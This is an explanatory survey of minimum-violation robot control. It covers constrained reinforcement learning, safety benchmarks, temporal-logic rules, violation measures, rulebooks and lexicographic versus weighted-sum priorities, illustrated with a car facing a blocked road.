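# Learning robot control that breaks as few safety rules as possible

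## When a robot cannot finish its task without breaking a rule

Minimum-violation control is a branch of robotics and machine learning that studies robots whose instructions conflict. Such a robot has a task, such as driving to an address, and a set of safety rules, but sometimes it cannot complete the task without breaking a rule. A rule here is any condition that an observer can check against what the robot did, such as "stay off the sidewalk". A violation is a moment, event or stretch of behaviour that breaks a rule. The minimum-violation objective is to complete the task while breaking the rules as little as possible.

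In the usual example, an automated car on a two-way street comes up behind a vehicle that has broken down in its lane. It can get past only by using the oncoming lane or the sidewalk, and the rules forbid both. Older methods for deriving a robot's behaviour from formal rules find a strategy that satisfies the whole specification if one exists, and report failure otherwise (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013, *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*). No such strategy exists on the blocked street, so the software reports failure and the car stays where it is.

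That answer is accurate, but it treats all violations alike. A few seconds across a painted line and a collision with a pedestrian both count as "not satisfied". Deleting the lane rule would get the car moving, but then nothing would keep it in its lane when the road was clear. Tůmová and colleagues keep all the rules, give each a priority, and look for behaviour that satisfies the most important ones, even if it temporarily breaks some lesser ones. Several of the same researchers then tested a planner based on this idea on an automated golf cart at the National University of Singapore (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*). The cart, which could travel at about 10 km/h while planning, moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled car and then returned to its own lane.

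Driverless taxis face the same conflict in ordinary traffic. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes how a Waymo taxi behind a stopped delivery truck must either cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, although it should do neither. How long a violation lasts also matters. In April 2024, a Waymo car in San Francisco crossed a solid line to overtake a group on electric scooters and unicycles. According to heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic*, the company admitted that the car stayed in the oncoming lane "longer than necessary", and a video shows it there for almost two blocks with several vehicles coming towards it. Standing still is not always safe either. Motor1 reports that in March 2026 a stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance crew on the way to a mass shooting in Austin until a police officer got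 in and drove it out of the way.

### States, policies, reward and cost

Most learning methods describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the definition that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give, an MDP has five parts:

- a set of states s (for the car: its position, its speed, the whereabouts of other vehicles);
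- a set of actions a (steering, braking, accelerating);
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward r(s, a), the number the system receives for progress on its task;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1.

"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters.

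A policy π assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over several actions. The sum of the rewards over an episode is the return, and ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Rule violations are measured separately from reward, by a cost c(s, a). A policy's expected total cost follows the same formula with c in place of r. In the simplest case, the cost is 1 for each time step that breaks a rule and 0 for every other step, so without discounting the total cost is the number of steps that break a rule.

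Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping reward and cost separate instead of subtracting points from the reward for violations. One reason is that nobody can check, before running the learning algorithm, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Another is that a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product carries little information about how to assemble another. Somebody still has to write the cost function correctly, and they concede that critics see this as moving the problem of specifying good behaviour elsewhere. They reply that a system could learn cost functions from human data, just as it can learn rewards.

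Rules can also be hard or soft. A robot may never break a hard rule, but it may break a soft one for a penalty or within a limit. In the golf cart's software, collision avoidance was a hard rule. The planner discarded any movement that passed through an obstacle, however much time it saved or however well it kept to the lane. The sidewalk and lane rules were soft. For learning systems, Kushwaha and colleagues make a related distinction between a limit on the expected total cost, which allows occasional violations, and a limit that must hold at every time step. They call the second kind challenging for learning and note that engineers often enforce it with a separate component that checks each action before the robot takes it.

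Making every rule hard can still leave the car stuck. In the 2013 formulation, the task was part of the specification, so the blocked street had no solution. In an MDP, the task is part of the reward, so a solution exists, but in it the car waits forever, breaking no rule and earning a very low return. Some states have no compliant policy at all, such as one where the car is already on the sidewalk when violations start being counted. The standard formulation excludes these states because Kushwaha and colleagues, like most of the field, assume that at least one policy meets the limits.

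### Planning with a model, learning by trial

If the designer knows the transition probabilities, or the equations of the robot's motion, the robot can plan. Tůmová and colleagues start from a finite map of regions and the moves between them, and search it for the best path. Reyes Castro and colleagues start from equations for a car with a limited turning radius and use random sampling to build a graph of reachable positions. For an MDP with a known model and a moderate number of states, linear programming finds the best policy that stays within given cost limits. These methods test candidates in the computer, so a route that ends on the sidewalk wastes only processing time.

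Often no such model exists. The behavior of a legged robot on rough ground, or of a car among human drivers, is hard to write down. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a model. The robot acts, records the resulting state, reward and cost, and adjusts its policy, repeating this many thousands or millions of times. But unless it has another source of information, the robot learns that an action breaks a rule only by taking it.

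Results in this field are easy to misread unless rule-breaking by the finished policy is reported separately from rule-breaking during training. Ray and colleagues measure the finished policy by its average total cost per episode at the end of training. They measure training by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of time steps. In their experiments, episodes last 1,000 steps and the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, so a training run that meets the limit on average has a cost rate of 0.025. Their simpler robots trained for 10 million steps, so even a run that kept to the limit throughout could contain 250,000 unsafe steps.

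In a simulator those steps harm nobody, and only the finished policy matters, provided that the simulator resembles the world closely enough. On a real robot, each of them can do harm. OpenAI's goal in *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied this work, is a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them. Ray and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the cost rate, which can be the same for a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe behaviour as for a steady one.

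### The common simulated tests

Researchers test most learning methods on Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. In Safety Gym, a robot crosses a cluttered floor in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Ray and colleagues supply three robots (a simple point that turns and moves, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three tasks (reach a goal, press a button, push a box), which they combine into 18 environments with safety constraints and 9 without. The things to avoid include marked areas on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software connecting it to MuJoCo stopped receiving updates. It added two more robots, tasks with speed limits, camera-only tasks, tasks for several robots and a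 pair of robotic hands, and compared 16 algorithms across 54 environments. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) calls Safety-Gymnasium the most widely used benchmark for safe learning in continuous control, and new papers such as *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) still report results on it.

Scores on these tests show how much task performance can fall when a robot must follow safety rules. On the speed-limit tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method that adjusts a penalty on cost during training, cut cost by 98% and reward by 45% compared with the same algorithm without constraints. On the harder navigation tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian earned about a quarter of the unconstrained return over all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments. With the four-legged robot, the return was roughly zero while the cost stayed close to the limit,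 so the robot, like the car that waits, committed few violations but made no progress.

Results had not changed much by 2026. Tomilin and colleagues built a faster test suite on the same pattern and ran seven safe-learning methods on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, making 24 cases, again with a limit of 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit in 96% of cases, but had the best return among the safe policies in only 2. P3O had the best return among the safe policies most often, in 8 cases, and stayed within the limit in 71%. All of these results come from simulation, and Ji and colleagues warn that results may not carry over to complex real settings.

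### A blocked road in numbers

We can compare the methods on one small example. A car has to reach an address, but a stalled vehicle blocks its lane. The car earns 100 points for arriving and loses 1 point per second, and the episode ends after 100 seconds. Two soft rules apply, "stay out of the oncoming lane" and "stay off the sidewalk", and the cost is the number of seconds the car spends breaking either. The car must never hit the stalled vehicle. It has up to four options, because a detour is open only on some days.

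| Option | Time | Violation | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the stalled vehicle | 100 s, never arrives | 0 s | −100 |
| Pass through the oncoming lane | 30 s | 6 s | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Pass over the sidewalk | 25 s | 2 s | 100 − 25 = 75 |
| Take the detour, when open | 90 s | 0 s | 100 − 90 = 10 |

There is no discounting, and each option always produces the outcome shown in the table. The best option depends on the designer's objective, and the literature contains at least four different objectives.

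With a **weighted sum**, the designer picks a weight w and the car maximises return minus w times the seconds of violation. With w = 5, driving on the sidewalk scores 75 − 10 = 65, which is higher than any other option, including the detour, which scores 10 when open. With w = 50, the sidewalk scores −25, so the car takes the detour if it is open and the sidewalk if it is not, since waiting scores −100. With w = 100, the sidewalk scores −125, so the car waits if there is no detour.

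**Maximising reward within a violation budget** means that the car seeks the highest return it can get while keeping the violation within a limit. The constrained MDP formalises this aim, and the simulated tests measure it. Suppose the car must commit to one route. A budget of 1 second rules out both ways past the obstacle. A budget of 2 seconds allows the sidewalk, and the car takes it even when the detour is open, because the sidewalk returns 75 and the detour 10, and this aim gives no reward for using less of the budget.

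If the task comes first, the car picks the option with the least violation among those that reach the goal, and uses return only to break ties. Reyes Castro and colleagues likewise put reaching the goal first, then minimise the "level of unsafety" (their measure of how badly a route breaks the rules), then minimise time. They assume that some route to the goal exists.

The car first looks for the smallest possible violation, then maximises return among the options that achieve it. *FAITH* (2026), a method for learning robots with unknown dynamics, works this way. If some policy can avoid unsafe states indefinitely, the robot maximises return while staying safe. If none can, it minimises the peak harm, which is the harm at the worst single moment, regardless of how long the violation lasts.

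| Aim | Detour open | Detour closed |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w = 5 | Sidewalk | Sidewalk |
| Weighted sum, w = 50 | Detour | Sidewalk |
| Weighted sum, w = 100 | Detour | Wait |
| Budget of 2 s | Sidewalk | Sidewalk |
| Budget of 1 s | Detour | Wait |
| Task first | Detour | Sidewalk |
| Violations first | Detour | Wait |

The last two aims, "task first" and "violations first", are easy to confuse because both rank their concerns in strict order (a lexicographic order) and both could be described as "break as few rules as possible". They lead to the same behavior when the detour is open. When it is closed, the car goes past the obstacle under "task first", with 2 seconds of violation and a return of 75, but sits behind the stalled vehicle until time runs out under "violations first". Both aims have uncomfortable results in extreme cases. "Task first" sets no limit on violations, so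 the car would drive on the sidewalk for a full minute if that were the only way through. Under "violations first", no task is important enough to justify a violation, so even an ambulance with a patient on board would wait.

The difference between them also depends on which rules are listed. Waiting breaks no rule here only because neither rule covers blocking the road. If another rule prohibited that and each second of waiting counted against it, waiting would add up to 100 seconds of violation. "Violations first" would then have the car pass the obstacle too.

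None of the four aims in the table selects the oncoming lane, because the sidewalk route is quicker and breaks a rule for less time. Most drivers would choose the oncoming lane because people walk on sidewalks, and the golf cart's designers ranked the sidewalk rule above the lane rules. Counting seconds of violation treats a second on the sidewalk as equal to a second in the oncoming lane, and none of the four aims corrects for that.

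## How violations are counted

The blocked-road example measured violations in seconds. A designer could instead count how many times the car breaks the rule, measure how far it goes over the line, or record only whether it breaks the rule. The choice can change which of two routes counts as safer.

Suppose a car has to pass a row of vans that stick out into its lane, and the rule is "stay out of the oncoming lane". On route A the car moves 0.4 metres over the centre line and stays there for 6 seconds. On route B it swerves 0.7 metres over the line three times, for 1 second each time, and returns to its lane between the vans.

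| Measure | Route A | Route B | Safer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate events | 1 | 3 | A |
| Time steps, at ten per second | 60 | 30 | B |
| Seconds | 6 | 3 | B |
| Greatest distance over the line | 0.4 m | 0.7 m | A |
| Distance multiplied by time | 2.4 m·s | 2.1 m·s | B |
| Any breach at all | yes | yes | tie |

The number of unsafe time steps is proportional to the number of unsafe seconds if every step lasts equally long, but it also depends on how often the controller acts. A limit of 25 unsafe steps allows 2.5 seconds of violation at ten steps per second and half a second at fifty. In some models, a step isn't a unit of time. *Quantitative Formal Methods for High-level Robot Path Planning* (Tůmová, 2013) divides a road into cells and counts each move to a neighbouring cell as one step, so the number of unsafe steps measures distance.

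The best measure of a violation depends on the danger the rule is meant to prevent. Time spent in the opposite lane matters most when the danger is an oncoming car, but the number of swerves probably matters more when the danger is confusing the driver behind.

### From a sentence to an automaton

To apply a rule such as "do not cross a solid line", software needs a definition of crossing. Reyes Castro and colleagues divide the road into regions and give each position of the car a set of labels, such as *rl* for the right lane, *ll* for the left lane, and *solid* or *dotted* for the type of centre line. They then represent a drive as a sequence of label sets, each with a duration.

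Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about such sequences. Its main operators are G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"), which it combines with the ordinary ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and") and ∨ ("or"). The golf cart's version works with pairs of labels. The pair (*rl*, *ll*) is true when the car is in the right lane now and in the left lane at the next moment. The rule about solid lines becomes:

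G ¬[ ((*rl*, *ll*) ∧ (*rl*, *solid*)) ∨ ((*ll*, *rl*) ∧ (*ll*, *solid*)) ]

In words, the car must never cross a solid line between the right and left lanes, in either direction. The formula printed in the 2013 paper applies "not" only to the right-to-left crossing. Taken literally, it allows the car to cross back from left to right, which the written rule forbids. Such slips are hard to spot. In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people can interpret specifications in a related logic. They respond that in practice experts write the specifications or engineers derive them from data.

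A program then translates the formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the labels step by step and tracks whether the car is obeying the rule. The automaton for the solid-line rule needs only one state. An arrow loops from this state back to itself for every pair of label sets except those that represent crossing a solid line. If the car crosses one, the automaton has no arrow to follow and rejects the drive.

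Rules that depend on the past need more states. One of Tůmová's rules requires a car that has just left the sidewalk to stay off it for at least four steps, which prevents it from weaving on and off. The automaton for this rule has five states: one for normal driving, one for being on the sidewalk, and three for counting the steps since the car left it. The fourth step off the sidewalk leads back to normal driving. A car that returns to the sidewalk during the count breaks the rule.

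### Deleting moments until the rule holds

An automaton of this kind gives only a yes or a no. To get a number, Reyes Castro and colleagues use the level of unsafety, which measures how much of a drive would have to vanish before the rest complied with the rule. If moment i lasts dᵢ and the rule has weight ϖ, the level of unsafety is

λ = min Σ ϖ · dᵢ

A drive's score is the smallest sum over deleted moments, taken across every set of moments whose deletion leaves a drive that follows the rule. A drive that already follows the rule needs no deletions and scores 0.

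Tůmová gives an example in which every moment counts as 1. A robot visits regions A, D, C, E, C and B in that order. The rule "never enter C" has weight 1, and both visits to C must be deleted to satisfy it, so the violation level is 2. The rule "visit D only after E" has weight 3, and deleting the visit to D is enough to satisfy it, so the violation level is 3.

In both cases the deleted moments are the obvious violations, but sometimes they are not. For example, the rule about staying off the sidewalk for four steps has weight 3 in the thesis. Suppose a car spends three steps on the sidewalk, two on the road, three more on the sidewalk, and then drives on along the road. Deleting either stretch of sidewalk removes three moments, for a total of 9. Deleting the two steps on the road gives a total of 6, because it joins the stretches into one long visit to the sidewalk, which this rule allows.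 The level of unsafety is therefore 6. A separate rule against being on the sidewalk at all would count the six steps on the sidewalk as violations.

Checking every possible set of deletions would take far too long, since a drive with 100 moments has about 10³⁰ of them. Tůmová avoids this by adding a loop to each state of the automaton. The loop accepts any label, adds a penalty of ϖ, and leaves the automaton in the same state, as if that moment had been deleted. The modified automaton accepts every drive, and she proves that the lowest total penalty for accepting a drive equals its level of unsafety, which an ordinary shortest-path search can find.

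Whether a violation's duration should count depends on the wording of the rule. Tůmová argues that the penalty for breaking "do not stay in the left lane" should grow the longer the car stays there, while the penalty for breaking "never enter the left lane" should be the same regardless of duration. She lets the designer choose for each rule. The golf cart's software likewise penalized wrong-way driving by duration and crossing the centre line once per crossing.

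In a simulation by Reyes Castro and colleagues, two obstacles stood in the car's lane, one after the other. When the only rules were against using the sidewalk and driving in the wrong direction, the planner returned the car to its own lane between the obstacles, and the route had a level of unsafety of 46.4. The researchers then added a rule against crossing the dotted centre line, with a weight of 10 for each crossing. With this rule, the planner kept the car in the wrong lane until it had passed both obstacles. This route had a level of unsafety of 84.1, compared with 87.4 under the same rules for the route that returned to its lane.

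The designers preferred the new route to avoid frequent lane switching. But the two routes' scores differ by less than 4%, and the planner chose the other route when there was no penalty for crossing. The weight of 10 reflects a judgement that one crossing is as bad as ten units of time spent driving the wrong way, and a somewhat different weight could reverse the result.

### Measuring the size of a breach

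The label *ll* shows that the car is in the left lane, but not how far it is into the lane. Signal temporal logic uses numbers instead of labels. Each basic condition has the form p ≥ 0. For example, p might be the distance in metres between the car and the left edge of its lane, which becomes negative once the car is over the edge.

The logic then gives every formula a robustness value, which measures by how much the drive keeps or breaks the rule. In the standard version that Halder and colleagues describe:

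- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the smaller of two values;
- "always" takes the smallest value over time;
- "eventually" takes the largest.

For the rule "always stay between the left and right edges of the lane", the value is the car's smallest distance to either edge during the drive. A value of 0.5 means the car never came within half a metre of an edge. In the example with the vans, route A has a value of −0.4 and route B has −0.7.

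"Always" keeps only the worst moment, so nothing else affects the score. If the car on route B had swerved once instead of three times, the value would still be −0.7. Ten further swerves of 0.6 metres wouldn't change it either, so a planner that maximises this value isn't penalised for them. Halder and colleagues compare two ways of passing a broken-down vehicle. One car returns to its lane afterwards and the other doesn't, but both receive the same value because their maximum distance from the lane is the same.

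Some versions of robustness measure how long a breach lasts but ignore its size. Others replace the minimum with an average, which works for simple rules but can mislead for compound ones. Halder and colleagues give an example with two conditions joined by "and", where the drive badly breaks one (−100) and barely satisfies the other (0.1). One averaging method gives −50 for the pair, which halves the apparent severity. Their own planner uses a measure that combines size and duration within each basic condition.

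### Average cost and the chance of any violation

The measures so far score a single drive, but a policy in an uncertain world produces many different drives, so the designer has to decide which property of the whole set to limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways of stating a safety constraint. One of the most popular limits the expected total cost. Another limits the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in the episode.

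Counting the episodes that contain a violation and counting the time steps spent in violation can rank policies in opposite orders. Suppose policy P breaks no rule in 99 out of 100 episodes but spends 500 time steps in violation in the remaining one, while policy Q spends 2 time steps in violation in every episode. Over 100 episodes, P has fewer episodes with a violation (1 versus 100), but Q spends fewer time steps in violation (200 versus 500).

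| | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps per episode | 5 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one violation | 1% | 100% |
| Chance of more than 10 unsafe steps | 1% | 0% |

Q is safer by expected cost, but P is much safer by the chance of any violation. Most people would choose Q if an unsafe step means touching a painted line, but not if it means touching a pedestrian, because Q takes an unsafe step on every trip.

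The compromise in the last row of the table tolerates small totals but limits the chance of large ones. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) studies such constraints and explains why they are harder to handle than a limit on the average. A small error in the model of the robot's surroundings can push some episodes over the threshold, so a policy that seemed to meet the constraint no longer does.

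A simple inequality connects expected cost with the chance of any violation. An episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps]

Wachi and colleagues explain that some researchers limit the expected number of violations instead of the probability of a violation, which is difficult to work with directly. If the expected count is at most 0.01, a violation occurs in at most 1% of episodes. However, this limit can reject policies that meet the 1% target. It would reject policy P, whose chance of a violation is exactly 1%, because P's expected count is 5. A limit on the expected count also only helps when it is below 1, so the usual limit of 25 in the simulated tests allows a violation in every episode.

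With a limit of zero the disagreement disappears, because costs are never negative and an average of zero means that violations have probability zero.

Expected cost is popular largely because it has the same form as the return, a sum over time steps, so methods that maximise return need little change to handle it. The probability of at least one violation, however, depends on the episode as a whole. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) notes that a suitable limit on summed costs can imply a limit on this probability, but that the two limits are not equivalent. A designer can remove the difference by assigning a cost of 1 to the first violation and 0 to any later ones, but then the state has to record whether a violation has already occurred.

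We can infer little about a particular drive from either quantity. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its own safety guarantee covers the expected cost, not every individual trajectory. Researchers also have to estimate the expected cost from a finite number of test episodes, so they can easily miss rare violations. Someone who tested policy P for 20 episodes would see no violations about 82% of the time.

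### Predicting whether a violation lies ahead

Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, 2025) argue that for a hard rule, adding up costs makes the learning problem needlessly difficult. To predict the sum, the robot must learn how many violations will follow and how long they will last, but it only needs to know whether any will occur. Their method, ACQL, learns to predict whether there will be a violation instead of the sum.

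The method begins with an automaton that represents both the task and its rules. Some states are dead ends, from which the robot can no longer complete the task. For every other state, the software collects the conditions that would lead directly to a dead end and negates them to get that state's safety condition. In one example, the robot has to reach goal 1 or goal 2 without entering an unsafe region, and then reach goal 3. Until it reaches goal 1 or goal 2, the safety condition is "not in the unsafe region". After that there is no safety condition, because the rest of the instruction doesn't mention the region.

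At each step the robot receives the robustness value c of the current safety condition, positive if it is keeping the condition and negative if not. It learns a function Q꜀(s, a), the lowest value it can expect from now on if it takes action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves its estimate towards the target

γ꜀ · min{ c, Q꜀(s′, a′) } + (1 − γ꜀) · c

where s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the policy takes there, and γ꜀ is a discount factor that rises towards 1 during training.

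Suppose the values along a drive are 0.8, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.6, where a negative value marks a violation. With γ꜀ equal to 1, the lowest value from each step onward is −0.4 for the first three steps and 0.6 for the last. The robot therefore gets a warning two steps before the violation, while it may still be able to turn away. It picks the action with the highest expected return among those whose predicted minimum is above zero. The threshold of zero has the same meaning in every task, whereas a limit on summed costs needs tuning.

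To test the change, Manganaris and colleagues trained a second version of ACQL with summed costs, trying four different limits and keeping the best. On simulated tasks with safety rules, the original succeeded in 75.4% of episodes and the summed-cost version in 4.6%. The gap is very large even given the wide variation between runs (the standard deviation for the original was 39 points). But an episode counted as a success only if the robot both completed the task and kept the rules, so the success rates alone don't show how often either version broke a rule. Many of the failures may have occurred because the robot never reached its final goal or didn't stay there. The reward, which counted the steps the robot spent near that goal in a 1,000-step episode, was 546 for the original and 8 for the summed-cost version.

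The earlier paper *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the number of violations because it gives the robot more to learn from than just whether the rules were satisfied or violated. This conflicts only partly with ACQL, which also receives a graded value at every step and doesn't discard the detail until it makes its prediction.

ACQL's constraint still averages over episodes, using the lowest value from each one. If that value is +1 in 90% of episodes and −1 in the other 10%, the average is 0.8, which is well above the threshold even though the robot breaks the rule in one episode out of ten.

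A more serious limitation for minimum-violation control is that a prediction of whether any violation will occur cannot distinguish a short violation from a long one. On the blocked road with the detour closed, ACQL would exclude both the sidewalk and the oncoming lane, and the car would wait. If the car were already on the sidewalk, every action might have a negative prediction, and ACQL's selection rule would then allow none of them. The proof that ACQL converges to the best policy assumes that every state has at least one acceptable action.

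## Which rule gives way when rules conflict

A designer can keep the car off the sidewalk by ranking the rules instead of adding up seconds. With this ranking, called a lexicographic order, the software compares two routes on the most important rule first and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as a dictionary sorts words by first letter, then by second.

Suppose the detour around the blocked road is closed, and the designer ranks arrival highest, followed by "stay off the sidewalk", "stay out of the oncoming lane", and travel time. Lower numbers are better in every column.

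| Option | Fails to arrive | Seconds on sidewalk | Seconds in oncoming lane | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 s |
| Oncoming lane | 0 | 0 | 6 | 30 s |
| Sidewalk | 0 | 2 | 0 | 25 s |

Waiting does worse in the first column and the sidewalk route does worse in the second, so the car takes the oncoming lane. Penalizing every second of violation equally can never produce this choice, because the sidewalk route has a higher return and fewer seconds of violation than the oncoming lane. If arriving ranked below the two rules, the car would wait, as it does under "violations first".

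The algorithm in *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (2013) searches for a motion that breaks only the lowest-priority rules, and for as short a time as possible.

### Priority classes and rulebooks

Designers often have no reason to rank every rule above or below every other. *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Slutsky and colleagues, 2020) gives each rule a priority and a weight. Rules with the same priority form a class. The planner can then add up the weighted violations in each class (measured, for instance, by the level of unsafety) and compare the totals, starting with the most important class.

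Suppose the sidewalk rule is alone in the upper class. The lower class contains the lane rule, with a weight of 1 per second, and the speed limit, with a weight of 3 per second. Passing the stalled vehicle at a legal speed takes 6 seconds in the oncoming lane, for a weighted total of 6. Speeding for 2 seconds would cut the time in that lane to 4 seconds but raise the total to 4 + 6 = 10, so the car keeps to the limit. Driving on the sidewalk would be worse than either option, however much it reduced the lower-class total.

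Rulebooks are more flexible still. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed them for the self-driving cars of the company nuTonomy. A rule here is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. The designer ranks the rules, but may give two of them equal rank or leave the order between them open. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

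for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

x may do worse on a rule only if it does better on a more important one. If the rules are ranked in a single line from most to least important, this is the lexicographic order. Censi and colleagues prove that preferences never form a cycle, even when the designer leaves some rules unranked relative to each other.

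In one of their examples, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the car has four possible paths:

- *a* ends at the obstacle;
- *b* stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle;
- *c* crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room;
- *d* does the same as *c* but is longer.

Getting past the obstacle ranks highest and a short path ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, and neither ranks above the other. Under this rulebook, *b*, *c* and *d* all beat *a*, and *c* beats *d*. But *b* is better than *c* on lane keeping and worse on clearance, so the two are incomparable.

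A robot in this position may take either *b* or *c*, since no other path is better than either. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter to the public and leave the rest to manufacturers. A planner still has to return one path, so nuTonomy's developers completed the priority order by ranking one rule above another, merging rules of equal rank into a single score, or adding a new rule below all the others. None of these changes reverses an existing preference between two outcomes. In tests with nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe, ranking clearance first made the planner cross the lane boundary to pass a stationary vehicle, while ranking lane keeping first kept the car in its lane, closer to the vehicle than the clearance rule permits.

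*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes ordinary weighted sums as the case in which all rules share one rank. Under the 2019 definition, however, equal rank alone doesn't make the planner add the rules up. If one path is better on one of two equally ranked rules and worse on the other, neither path ranks above the other until somebody chooses the weights. In another test on the Zoe, the developers merged a rule against changing lanes near an intersection with a rule against sharp turns, and the planned path depended on the weight they gave to turning.

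A designer can say how to share violations among the rules without ranking or weighting them. *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (2018) gives the example of a museum robot that should stay out of the library and out of a narrow passage when it is occupied, but must use one or the other to get around. One way of comparing strategies favours a robot that alternates between the two routes, keeping each rule some of the time, while reversing the order of comparison favours one that always keeps one rule and always breaks the other. Which is better depends on the application.

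### Rewards for the rules a robot keeps

In their 2013 formulation, Tůmová and colleagues give each specification a reward instead of a place in a strict order. The robot earns the reward if its whole path satisfies the specification, and the planner maximises the total. On the blocked road, suppose arriving is worth 10, staying off the sidewalk 5 and staying out of the oncoming lane 2. Driving in the oncoming lane then earns 15, driving on the sidewalk 12 and waiting 7.

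This method gives the same answer as the ranking but has two weaknesses. A car that has broken the lane rule for one second has already lost the 2 points, so returning to the lane sooner does not raise its reward. Several minor rules can also outweigh a major one. If a route over the sidewalk kept three minor rules worth 2 points each that every other route broke, it would earn 6 points and lose only 5 for breaking the sidewalk rule.

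Well-chosen weights remove the second weakness. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives each rule an error weight of 2ᵐ, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. With four ranked rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking the top rule adds 8 to the total error and breaking the other three adds 7, so summing the weights reproduces the ranking exactly.

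### When one weighted sum can replace a ranking

The doubling trick works because each rule is either kept or broken. It extends to violation scores that are whole numbers with a known maximum. If a drive can contain at most 100 whole seconds in the oncoming lane, each with a weight of 1, then a weight of 101 per whole second on the sidewalk ensures that the sidewalk rule takes priority. The planner of Halder and colleagues similarly packs ranked scores into one number by bit-shifting.

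If scores can take any value, no fixed weight is enough to ensure that the higher-ranked rule always comes first. If the sidewalk rule is weighted 101 to 1, a hundredth of a second on the sidewalk adds 1.01 to the penalty, while 2 seconds in the oncoming lane add 2, so the car clips the sidewalk. With a weight of a million, the car could still choose a smaller breach. In *Lexicographic Descent*, Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues cite the stronger result that no formula can turn two real-valued scores into one real number and preserve their lexicographic order.

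Penlington and colleagues use weights that change during the search. With two rules, the sidewalk rule might have a weight of 1 and the oncoming-lane rule a weight of 1/k, where k grows step by step. Spending 0.01 seconds on the sidewalk then adds 0.01 to the weighted sum, and spending 5 seconds in the oncoming lane adds 5/k. Once k exceeds 500, the oncoming lane has the lower sum, which matches the ranking. They prove that every pair of options has such a threshold. But the threshold differs from pair to pair, and very unequal weights make the optimisation numerically unstable, so the algorithm starts with a small k and increases it as it improves the route.

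The usual alternative is to solve one level at a time. The solver minimises the top rule's violation, holds it there, then moves to the next rule. Lower rules play no part while it works on the top one, so it can settle on a route that no small change improves, although a lower rule would have pulled it towards a better one. In the driving case study, Lexicographic Descent outperformed this level-by-level method. Despite the name, its proof guarantees nothing about how well the route does on rules below the top one. It shows only that the search approaches points where no small change reduces the top rule's violation to first order, which the level-by-level method also guarantees.

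A car at a particular moment has a limited set of possible trajectories, so a single weighted sum may still work there. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026), from the truck-automation company TORC Robotics, examines whether it does. Model predictive control (MPC) plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and plans again, often ten or more times per second. With L priority levels, exact ranking takes L + 1 optimisations each time, while a weighted sum takes one.

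Let Vᵢ(z) be the violation of trajectory z at level i, and J(z) its cost in performance. The sum with weights wᵢ selects the trajectory z* that the ranking selects if, for every possible trajectory z,

J(z) + Σ wᵢVᵢ(z) ≥ J(z*) + Σ wᵢVᵢ(z*)

This is close to a definition, and the useful result is a way to find weights that satisfy it. A linear program finds suitable weights, and a safety margin around them, when the problem is convex and penalties are proportional to the size of the breach. Roughly, a problem is convex if blending two possible trajectories gives another that is no worse than their average. Real driving isn't convex, so the researchers apply the theory to a simplified version of the problem at each step.

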